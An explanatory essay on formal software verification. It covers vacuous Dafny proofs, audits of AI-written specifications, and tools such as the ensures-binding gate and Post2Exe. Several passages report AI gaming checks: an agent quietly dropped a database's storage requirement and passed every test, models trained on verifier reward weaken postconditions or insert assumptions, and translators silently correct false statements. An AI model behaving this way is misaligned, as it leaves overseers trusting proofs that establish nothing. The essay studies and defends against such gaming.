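A team led by Kim Morrison wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. Compression removes repetition from data so that it takes less space, and the software that does this well is complicated. It searches for repeated passages, replaces them with references to earlier ones, and gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. However, Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes one essential requirement that takes a single line. For any data d and any compression setting s:

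decompress(compress(d, s)) = d

This property covers a lot of code. If the program copies a passage from the wrong place, gives two symbols the same code or loses the last byte of a file, some data will not come back intact, and no proof of the property can exist. Someone who wants to know what lean-zip guarantees can read the line above and ignore how the compression works.

A program that returned the data unchanged, without compressing it, would satisfy the property. The property also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, which `compress` would never have produced, or the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in Lean's runtime that was discovered in the verified program.

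Lorica argues that such a property could also speed up development. In Lorica's example, an AI agent made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data, and the result passed every test. If the specification had required the database to return whatever it had stored, even after a restart, the verifier would have rejected the change. Similarly, an agent working on lean-zip can try a faster algorithm, because the verifier will accept it only with a proof that decompression still returns the original data.

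These projects suit proof because their specifications are far simpler than their code. A statement that no input crashes the program is the same length for a small library as for a large one. Translation has the same advantage. In lf-lean, Theorem Labs used a tool that reads the original Rocq program and automatically produces the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes another short property, that every transaction the Monad blockchain accepts can pay its fee. The company reports that its verification work found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when reviewing the code.

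Other specifications are longer. Bursuc and colleagues note that some simply repeat the algorithm. The proof then shows that two versions of the same procedure agree, and both will contain any mistake in the idea behind them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing its assumptions.

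The bank would face both situations. The specification "No sequence of operations leaves the balance below zero" is one line, and it constrains every deposit, withdrawal, fee and correction in the program, even if the code for them runs to thousands of lines. But a specification of the interest rules would be about as long as the code, because it has to include every rate, every rounding rule and what happens in a leap year. Somebody at the bank would still have to read all of it, and could miss a wrong rate there as easily as in the program.

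## Verified programs whose proofs say too little

A short specification can fail more completely than a long one with an unnoticed error, such as a wrong interest rate. If the short specification requires nothing, or too little to matter, the verifier accepts faulty code and reports the same success as for a useful proof.

### Four empty proofs

The bank's withdrawal method in Dafny takes a balance and an amount, and returns the sum paid and the rest. The four versions below all start with that same first line, and Dafny accepts every one of them. The first has no postcondition:

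```
{ paid := amount; rest := balance - amount; }
```

This method pays any amount from any account. Dafny still checks that a program never divides by zero or reads past the end of a list, and that its loops finish, but this method has no divisions, list reads or loops.

The second has a postcondition that is too weak:

```
  ensures rest >= 0
{ paid := amount; rest := 0; }
```

A bank's specification forbids overdrafts, and the code satisfies it by recording a balance of zero after every withdrawal. A customer with $100 can withdraw $1 million, because the specification doesn't require the new balance to equal the old one minus the amount withdrawn.

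Language models make subtler mistakes of this kind. One task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required paired numbers to have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

The third version has a precondition that no input can meet:

```
  requires 0 < amount <= balance && balance < 0
  ensures  rest >= 0
{ paid := amount; rest := balance - amount; }
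```

The comparison at the end of the first line mistakenly uses "<" instead of ">=", so the precondition requires the balance to be both positive and negative. Dafny has to prove the postcondition only for inputs that meet the precondition. No input does, so the proof would succeed whatever the code did. The verifier would reject any call to this method from other Dafny code, but the compiled Python version omits the precondition, so ordinary Python code can call it freely.

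The fourth leaves an unproved assumption in the proof:

```
  ensures rest >= 0
{ paid := amount; rest := balance - amount;
  assume {:axiom} rest >= 0; }
```

Like Verus, Dafny accepts an "assume" statement without proof.

A contradiction can also be spread over several lines that each look reasonable. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a search function that has not yet been written. Its postcondition is that the result lies strictly between two given positions. Another method calls it with positions 0 and 1, which have no position between them. From that contradiction, Dafny proved that an item in a list containing only 42 and 43 equals 45, and by default gave no warning.

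### Comparing the specification with the original

These shortcuts become more likely when developers train a language model by rewarding it for programs that the verifier accepts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can raise its reward by weakening a postcondition, tightening a precondition to exclude difficult inputs, or inserting an assumption. The paper therefore adds an audit that overrules the verifier. The audit extracts the specification from each submitted program, requires it to match the original exactly, and searches for unproved assumptions.

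A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that passes the verifier with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on an assumption scores −2 or less, so cheating always earns less than an honest attempt. The success rate of the largest model trained rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one set of Dafny tasks.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser comparison during repair, which requires every original condition to be present but allows new ones. On its own, this would let a language model add the precondition "false", but the system also has a second language model look for cheating, and the final evaluation rejects any change to the specification it supplied.

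All these comparisons need an original that somebody trusts. When a language model writes the specification as well as the code, there isn't one.

### Dafny as an intermediate language

Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, built a chatbot that works this way. The user asks in English for a Python program. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a specification in Dafny and describes it to the user in English. Once the user agrees, the model writes code and a proof, and tries again until the verifier accepts them. Dafny's compiler then translates the result into Python. The user never sees the Dafny program, which corresponds to OMG's platform-independent model because it could also be translated into Java.

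In a demonstration, the researchers asked for a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, and deliberately mistyped "n-3" as "n-4" in the formula. The mistyped formula didn't define every number in the sequence, so the chatbot added an extra starting value and mentioned this in its summary. The researchers noticed the addition and corrected the formula, but a less attentive user would have received a verified program for the wrong sequence.

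The chatbot produced a verified program for 144 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and 127 of these passed the tests. That is 77% of all tasks, compared with 86% when the same language model wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever the Dafny route failed would have raised the pass rate to about 88%.

The specification for the number sequence was good because it defined the sequence as a mathematical function and required the program's result to equal that function's value. But the sample answers that the researchers gave the language model to imitate had a different form. The published one contains a description in a comment, a method with no postcondition, and a few test cases marked "expect". Dafny checks an "expect" statement when the program runs, but assumes it is true during verification.

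### The audit by Vempaty and colleagues

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt this system with a newer language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the published sample answer. They then examined what its proofs established. They distinguish three levels, which they call surfaces:

1. Accepted: the verifier reports no errors.
2. Bound to a specification: the proof has to establish something that a separate specification file defines.
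3. Faithful to the requirement: the specification captures what people wanted.

For the second level they wrote a simple check, the ensures-binding gate. Suppose a method has postconditions E₁ to Eₙ, and S is its specification file. The method passes if:

n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ names a predicate or function defined in S

A predicate is a named condition that is either true or false. The gate only looks for names in the program's syntax tree, which is its parsed text. It does not prove anything about the program, and it takes less than a hundredth of a second.

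Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. The specification file could define a correct answer like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
}
```

The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. Now suppose the method is:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
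{ result := 0; }
```

This method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The verifier accepts it because the method never mentions MaxCorrect, so there is no result to prove. The gate rejects it. If somebody adds the line "ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)", the verifier rejects it too, because 0 isn't in the list.

But suppose the language model had also written the predicate, and had written it badly:

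```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }
```

With the "ensures" line in place, the method that returns 0 passes both the verifier and the gate. Only a third-level check, such as testing whether the predicate accepts a known wrong answer, would find the fault.

Vempaty and colleagues generated ten programs for each task in HumanEval and two other sets of Python exercises:

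| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that pass the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the gate passed about 31 of the 1,625 accepted programs. A company that reported only the acceptance rate would appear to have proved nearly all its programs correct.

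On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the original tests, but the proofs contributed little to this. Accepted programs with a postcondition passed less often (80.2%) than those without one (94.2%). The language model may have written postconditions mainly for harder tasks, and the study can't separate that from any effect of the postconditions.

### What the audit can and cannot support

The system was never asked for postconditions, and the sample answer had none. The language model copied that answer's form, so the low figures probably reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues blame the single "verified" percentage rather than Li and colleagues' design. They tested only one language model, and the 2025 chatbot may have produced more postconditions than their reconstruction did.

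A sound postcondition also fails the gate if it is written directly above the method instead of naming a predicate from the specification file. The full condition for a maximum, copied into an "ensures" line, would guarantee as much as MaxCorrect, but the gate would reject it. On HumanEval, 3.4% of accepted programs had postconditions that failed the gate, and some of these may have been sound. The 94.7% with no postcondition at all matter more, because their proofs would establish nothing about the programs' answers however the files were organised.

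Language models asked to write specifications rarely leave them completely empty. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 accepted Verus programs for which language models had written the preconditions and postconditions. For each program, they used Verus to try to prove that its precondition was always false or its postcondition always true, and the proof succeeded for only 104.

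Many of the other specifications were doubtful. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all the study's checks, although some failures meant only that Verus couldn't complete a proof. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its postcondition fixed the length of the answer but didn't require the answer to come from the collection, so it allowed [9] as the answer for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

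A tool with a higher acceptance rate can also produce emptier specifications. When both tools used GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0% of the programs from an adapted version of AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's programs had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

### Programs that passed the gate and failed their tests

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, in which AI agents write a specification, code and a proof in Dafny, and a compiler translates the result. Emergence AI's *VCG*, the developers' account of the system, reports that in an early internal audit, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted would have failed the gate. VCG now applies the gate during repair, so every component it labels as verified has passed it.

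For the second experiment, VCG wrote programs in Rust, and the researchers counted only those in which every component was verified. They then ran tests that the system had never seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed the tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Some of these failures probably come from wrong specifications, since the gate cannot distinguish a good predicate from a bad one. But a test can also fail because the translation into Rust is faulty, the test itself is wrong, or the program is too slow, and the researchers didn't sort the failures by cause.

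Inefficiency alone can account for many failures. Breen and colleagues checked specifications for the easy and medium tasks in a set of competition problems, then gave them to their system, which produced 127 verified programs. When they compiled these to Python, 89 failed the original tests. All 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so they allowed slow methods.

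Emergence AI says VCG's main failure is specification drift, in which the AI misreads the requirement when writing the specification. Its figures for LiveCodeBench fit this only partly. About 3% of all samples gave a wrong output, while 12% stopped with an error and 10% ran out of time. These samples include unverified programs, so the figures can't establish what caused the Rust failures.

Passing the tests didn't show that the specification was right. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification.

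### Vacuity detection in hardware

Chip designers encountered empty proofs in the 1990s, when they used model checkers to confirm properties of their designs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses "an acknowledgment follows every request" as the standard example of such a property. If a design mistake prevents the chip from ever sending a request, the property is true and the model checker reports what is called a vacuous pass.

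In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes for a restricted set of properties. The underlying idea, as Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, explain it, is to look for a property that still holds after somebody makes it stricter. For the acknowledgment, it works like this:

1. The model checker confirms the property: always (request ⇒ eventually acknowledgment).
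2. A tool replaces the part about the acknowledgment with "false", which nothing can satisfy. The new property is: always (request ⇒ false). This means that no request ever happens.
3. The model checker tries the new property. If it fails, the chip does send requests, so the original property depended on the acknowledgments. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous.

The same method would work on the bank's design model. Suppose the property is "if the bank charges a fee to a frozen account, the balance stays at zero or above", but the designer has forgotten to include the event that freezes an account. The property passes, but so does the stricter one, "the bank never charges a fee to a frozen account", which shows the designer that the model contained no cases for the first check to test.

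Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to cover more kinds of properties and examine their parts more closely. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, and that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a designer might keep a property for a feature that the current chip doesn't use.

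A tool can't make a postcondition stricter if the program has none, but it can check whether changing the code would break the proof. Tomb and Joshi brought this method, called coverage, to Dafny. Repeating the proof after every possible change would take too long, so they label each statement and condition, and the solver reports which labels it used. Code that the solver didn't use could be replaced with almost anything without breaking the proof. When they checked only that a binary search reads within the list, the proof didn't depend on the lines that return the answer.

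In four collections of Dafny code, including encryption software from Amazon, the tool found 17 places where somebody had written "assume false" to avoid a difficult proof. In one collection, 69 warnings came from a contradiction in the background rules that Dafny adds to every program, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. Another 31 concerned deliberate proofs by contradiction and were harmless. The median check took at most 6% longer than usual, though a few difficult proofs slowed down much more.

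For the Max method with no postcondition, coverage would show that the proof doesn't depend on the line that sets the result. It would not catch the error in the version with the weak predicate. Changing the 0 in that version to −1 would violate "result >= 0", so the tool counts the line as covered and gives no warning, even though the method returns 0 instead of 7 for [5, 3, 7].

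## Specifications that AI writes from ordinary language

When a language model writes the specification, people can check it only against a requirement in ordinary language, which may have more than one reasonable meaning.

### Three readings of "must never be overdrawn"

The bank's one firm rule is that an account "must never be overdrawn". Write b for the balance, p for the total of card payments that the bank has approved but not yet settled, and L for the overdraft limit it has agreed with the customer, which is zero for most accounts. A language model could reasonably turn the rule into any of these:

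| Reading | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Balance only | Any operation that runs alone and starts with b ≥ 0 ends with b ≥ 0 |
| Agreed limit | b + L ≥ 0 at every moment |
| Pending payments | b − p ≥ 0 at every moment |

The balance-only version has the form of an ordinary Dafny specification. It forbids agreed overdrafts, ignores pending card payments, and does not cover overlapping withdrawals. The agreed-limit version permits overdrafts up to the limit, and the words "at every moment" extend it to overlapping withdrawals. The pending-payments version also covers overlapping withdrawals, but it forbids agreed overdrafts. It also counts money the customer has already spent by card.

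Now take a program that handles withdrawals like this:

```
lock (account) {
  if (amount > 0 && amount <= balance) { balance = balance - amount; }
}
```

The lock makes withdrawals happen one at a time. Suppose fees have a similar guard, and the program returns a card payment unpaid if the balance doesn't cover it on the day it settles. No operation can then take the balance below zero, so a verifier could prove both the balance-only and the agreed-limit versions. The pending-payments version is false, because if an account holds $100 and a $60 card payment is pending, the program still allows an $80 withdrawal, which leaves b − p at minus $40.

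Two other programs give different results:

| Program | Balance only | Agreed limit | Pending payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays up to the balance, one withdrawal at a time | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Pays up to the balance, but withdrawals can overlap | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Pays up to the agreed limit, one withdrawal at a time | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |

A proof or a counterexample can settle every entry in this table, but neither can show which column the bank meant.

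Somebody at the bank has to decide which reading is meant, even if the program follows the strictest one. A program that pays only what is left after pending payments, and approves card payments by the same test, would satisfy all three versions. But the bank also wants its machines to pay every withdrawal that the rule permits. If a customer with $100 and an agreed limit of $200 asks for $150, the agreed-limit reading then requires the machine to pay and the other two require it to refuse, and no program can do both.

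### How often AI drafts the right specification

Researchers usually measure drafting on programming contest problems, which have careful descriptions and official answers. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming practice and contests. Each comes with a Verus specification that experts reviewed, a working Rust program, a proof and a large set of tests. Ten language models had one attempt at each task. These are four of them:

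| | Code | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

For the proof column, the models received a correct specification and correct code. When specifications were graded, a precondition had to be logically equivalent to the experts' version, so one that allowed a few harmless extra inputs counted as wrong.

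The proof scores, published in May 2026, are out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for every problem in the collection. A typical proof took about three minutes and cost $1.20. These proofs were in Lean, but in a separate trial with Verus, Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

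Serbanuta and colleagues used the experts' specifications, so their result doesn't show how well AI drafts specifications from English. They still had to restate each specification in a form their tool could turn into a Lean theorem. A conventional program restated 768 of them and AI agents restated the other 239, and tests and reviews found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. Translating one formal text into another is easier to get right and to check than drafting from English, because the formal original has a single meaning.

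*Verus-SpecGym* tested how well language models write specifications under easier conditions. Its 581 tasks also come from Codeforces, but the models worked as agents that could run Verus, try their specifications on three sample cases and correct them. Each task had a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every hidden test on 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three open-weight models tested scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

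Many of the failed specifications left something out. One problem gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function that compares two rectangles by this ratio but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. Codex could usually solve the problems it had specified wrongly. The researchers could test its Python solutions to 187 of them, and 153 were correct.

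The results also varied between attempts. When Codex tried all 581 tasks three times, it succeeded at least once on 75.6% of them but every time on only 34.8%.

Contest problems rarely involve the things that make ordinary software awkward, such as shared memory, missing values and errors. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 tasks that include them, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The language model has to write its code from its own specification, so a mistake in the specification carries through to the code.

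To grade a specification, the researchers compare it with a list of conditions that people derived from the requirement. The comparison runs in opposite directions for preconditions and postconditions:

required precondition ⇒ generated precondition

generated postcondition ⇒ required postcondition

For example, a generated precondition limiting withdrawals to $10 would make the method easier to prove correct, but it would fail the comparison because the bank also allows larger amounts. A task counts as a success only if the specification covers the whole list and the verifier accepts the code.

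Qian and colleagues found that the specifications the models wrote remained a major bottleneck. More detailed specifications didn't always produce more verified programs, probably because they also give the verifier more to prove. Their system, CodeNova, has the language model split the requirement into small separate conditions. The model then translates these into the formal language, checks that it has covered them all, writes the code and repairs it using the verifier's messages. CodeNova improved every measure, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the best results with it. However, the same model reads the requirement and checks the coverage, so the check can miss a misreading of the requirement.

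Repair loops mostly fix errors in a draft's syntax and types, using the verifier's error messages. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a loop that raised by 36 to 52 percentage points the share of tasks ending in verified C code that matched the requirement. Without the loop, 142 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks were not valid input for the verifier. Error messages cannot reveal that a draft leaves out part of the requirement, such as pending payments.

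Showing a language model existing code along with the requirement can make the specification it writes worse. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), the code shown to the model was always faulty. Reviewers judged only 15 of 50 specifications by GPT-5.5 correct, and labelled 19 "misled".

### Silent correction in mathematics

Two other studies of AI translation into formal language concern mathematics rather than software. They are useful here because a mathematical statement has a more settled meaning than a bank's rule, and errors in translating it are easier to identify.

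In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The best of the original eight systems, an agent built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them. Two language models then compared each translation with the textbook and accepted translations for 57.7% of the 227 statements. People reviewed all 67 valid translations that the models had rejected, and a majority of reviewers found real errors in 54. At least 24% of the textbook statements had therefore become valid Lean statements with a different meaning. Feedback from Lean was the main reason the agent produced more valid translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the comparison with the textbook.

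Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted after a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, although the reviewers' verdicts on earlier translations had matched people's well. Newer models would probably also score higher on software specifications than models did in the spring. The gains on theorems may not fully carry over, though, because readers have to guess what a rule like the bank's means, which is rarely true of a theorem in a textbook.

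In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) examined how AI systems translate text that is wrong. They took correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems, changed each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step is a false formal statement, so if a prover can prove the translation, the system has changed the step's meaning. The researchers call this silent correction.

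In one example, a correct step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and contains the number 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. A system called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in the original version, but declared it to be a natural number in the false one. The solution is about 1.46, so this declaration made the premise impossible, and Lean accepted a proof of the false result.

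All four systems trained specially for this kind of translation silently corrected many errors, and the ones that translated correct steps best did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less. One likely reason is that developers train the specialised systems mainly on true statements, so a translation that a prover can prove looks like a good one.

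The same fault in a software specification would hide mistakes that people need to see. Suppose an example in the bank's document has a typing error, so that a customer with $100 withdraws $80 and has $30 left. A faithful translation would conflict with the rest of the specification, so the proof would fail and somebody would find the error. But if the translation added an impossible precondition, like the withdrawal method's requirement that the balance be both positive and negative, the proof would succeed. Even if the AI made the sensible repair of changing $30 to $20, it should tell the bank, because the error might be in the $80.

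### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

A specification can be tested much like a program. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a small program. The program checks whether a given input and output satisfy the postcondition. For example, withdrawing $30 from an account with $100 should leave $70. The postcondition "rest >= 0" accepts $70 but also accepts a wrong balance of $71, so it is too weak.

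The method needs many plausible wrong outputs, which the researchers produced in three ways. They had a language model write five subtly broken versions of each correct program and kept those that passed some tests but not all. They used a conventional tool to make small changes to the code, such as replacing "<=" with "<". They also altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. A typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs.

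Post2Exe could convert 85% of the collection's postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. One of the 60 was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8. Post2Exe could not convert postconditions with certain features, such as conditions on infinitely many values, and these were more common in the harder problems.

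Tests that contain only correct answers can't catch specifications that also accept wrong ones. In *Verus-SpecGym*, 76.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the correct answers, but only 57.8% also rejected all the wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers came from Codeforces "hacks", in which contestants look for inputs that break a rival's program. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed.

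Wang and colleagues measured how much a smaller set of tests can catch. They made 943 deliberate changes to specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to a trusted reference, then ran about 15 tests per task:

| Change to the specification | Number of changes | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too loose | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too loose | 415 | 334 |
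| Postcondition too strict | 72 | 0 |

The tests missed about a fifth of the loose postconditions, the most dangerous of these changes. They could not catch the strict postconditions because the program that supplied the correct answers also met the stricter condition. They missed some loose preconditions because every invalid input in the tests broke two conditions at once. For example, a specification without the rule against negative amounts would still reject a request for minus $5 from a frozen account because the account is frozen, so the test would not reveal the missing rule.

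Of the accepted AI-written specifications that passed all their tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference specification. Some of the others may also have been equivalent, and some of the references were wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers found a likely defect in 36 of them. One of these described the smallest number in a list without requiring it to be in the list. Every accepted AI specification for that task included this requirement. After the researchers added it to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 AI specifications equivalent.

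All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answers. A contest site publishes those answers, but the bank's rule doesn't specify the right answer to a request for $80 when $60 is pending. If an AI also writes the tests, it will probably give the answer that fits its own reading of the rule.

### Using one language model to check another

The easiest check is to ask a language model whether the specification matches the requirement. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 of its own specifications this way. It approved 49 of the 191 that tests had found faulty, a miss rate of 25.7%, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. About one in seven of the specifications it approved was therefore faulty.

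A judge tends to share the writer's misunderstandings because it reads the same words and was trained on similar text. If a language model takes "overdrawn" in a bank's rule to mean a balance below zero, it will write b ≥ 0. When the same model compares b ≥ 0 with the rule, it is likely to read the rule the same way and find nothing missing. The requirement also affects what the judge expects to see. After reading "sort this list", it may assume that a condition requiring increasing order describes sorting, even if the condition would also accept an empty list as the output.

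Agreement between two language models, even from different companies, is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Most of these decisions were right; in one sample, people confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that both models had accepted.

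Clover, a system that Chuyue Sun and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether three texts agree, instead of two: the code, its formal specification and a description in English. One part of the system reconstructs the code from the other texts. If the bank's specification required only that the balance stay at zero or above, the reconstructed method might refuse every withdrawal, and comparing it with the original code would show that the specification was too weak. An error goes undetected only if it appears consistently in all three texts. This is unlikely for a slip such as a wrong index, but a misreading of the requirement can easily affect the code and the specification in the same way.

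Another approach, used in the tool *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is to have one language model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The translation described a method that returned all elements except the last, so the second model could detect that the specification removed the wrong element.

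The Dafny part of their test set has 362 pairs of requirements and specifications, based on the textbook programs that Sun and colleagues had collected to test Clover. Half of the pairs are faulty, yet the verifier accepts every faulty specification with its code. The blind method caught 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly flagged about 8% of the good ones. A single model that was given both texts, and the same instructions about harmless differences and common errors, caught 92.3% and wrongly flagged about 14%, so most of the blind method's benefit was in fewer false alarms. On mathematical statements in Lean, the blind method also raised fewer false alarms but caught only 88.4% of the faulty pairs, compared with 95.9% for the single model. In a variant where the judge was also given the specification, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

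The researchers made most of the faulty pairs by damaging good ones, so each of those contains a definite mistake. Ambiguous requirements are harder to check. A blind translation of the balance-only version might read "no operation that runs alone takes the balance below zero". A judge would probably accept this as the meaning of "must never be overdrawn", since neither sentence mentions pending payments. A bank employee might notice "runs alone" and ask what happens when two withdrawals overlap.

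### Letting people decide

People can settle an ambiguity without reading a formal specification if they see a case in which two readings give different results. A solver can find such cases. To separate the balance-only version from the pending-payments version, it looks for a balance, a pending total and a withdrawal a such that:

b − a ≥ 0 and b − a − p < 0

One solution is b = $100, p = $60 and a = $80. The tool can then show a bank employee this question: "An account holds $100, and a $60 card payment is due to settle on Monday. Should the machine pay out $80 today?" If the employee answers no, the balance-only version is too weak. A second question tests whether the bank allows agreed overdrafts, using the example of a customer with $100 and an agreed limit of $200 who asks for $150.

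These questions are easy to answer and leave a record of what the bank decided. However, they distinguish only between existing drafts. If every draft treats fees on frozen accounts the same way, the solver finds no disagreement, and nobody asks about those fees. The language model should therefore produce several different drafts, and people should be able to add their own cases.

Somebody also has to approve the complete specification. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, makes human sign-off a step in its PDD Kit. When Xie and colleagues reviewed their specifications, at least two experts checked each problem, which took about seven minutes on average. The median specification had 26 lines. Across all the checks, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction. The first round of expert review found 45, Post2Exe found another 60, and further human review found the remaining 27.

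Specifications that reviewers disagreed about were often flawed. They disagreed about 13 preconditions, and all 13 needed correction. They also disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert, and discussion showed that 10 of the 21 were incomplete. One disputed specification was for a function that calculates how many burgers of two kinds would use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. It allowed the function to return an empty answer even when a solution existed.

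These reviewers were experts in formal verification and had a clear problem description to compare with each specification. At the bank, the person who can read Dafny is probably not the person who knows the overdraft policy, and the review needs both. The Dafny expert can check that a condition is neither empty nor impossible, and the policy expert can decide whether Friday's card payment counts against Saturday's withdrawal.

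## Specifications inferred from code or learned from data

Many programs have no written requirements. A bank might still run thirty-year-old account software after the people who knew the overdraft policy have retired. A tool can infer a specification from what the program does, but that specification will include the program's mistakes.

### Properties that hold in every run

Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced around 2000, infers preconditions, postconditions and invariants from recorded runs of a program. It starts with a long list of simple candidates, such as "x is never zero", "x is less than y" and "x equals its old value minus y". It then discards every candidate that a recorded run contradicts and reports the rest, except those that could easily have held by chance.

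Suppose the bank's old program has a small bug. It pays a withdrawal only if the amount is less than the balance, when it should also pay if the two are equal. Here are four recorded calls:

| Balance before | Amount | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $30 | Paid | $70 |
| $60 | $20 | Paid | $40 |
| $200 | $199 | Paid | $1 |
| $50 | $50 | Refused | $50 |

With enough recordings like these, a tool such as Daikon could propose three properties of every paid withdrawal:

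1. The new balance equals the old balance minus the amount.
2. The amount is at most $199.
3. The new balance is greater than zero.

The first property is right. The $199 limit appears only because the recordings include no larger withdrawal, and it would disappear as soon as somebody recorded one. The requirement that some money remain comes from the bug, and more recordings would not remove it, because the old program never pays out a whole balance.

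If the bank used this list as the specification for a new program, the verifier would reject a correct withdrawal method and accept one that copied the bug. Customers still couldn't withdraw their last cent, which they must do to close an account. A bank employee who read the list might notice the problem, but only by comparing the list with a policy that the recordings don't contain.

In 2002 Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus applied a similar idea to the order in which programs call each other's operations, and called it specification mining. They assumed that working programs mostly get the order right, so their tool summarises the most frequent sequences as a state machine. If 99 programs lock an account before reading its balance and one reads the balance first, the exception is probably a bug. But if all 100 read the balance first, that order becomes the rule, and the specification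 would allow the overlapping withdrawals that can overdraw an account.

Write O for the old program, N for the new one, S for the inferred specification and R for the requirement. The tool chooses S so that O satisfies it, and a verifier can prove that N does too:

O ⊨ S and N ⊨ S

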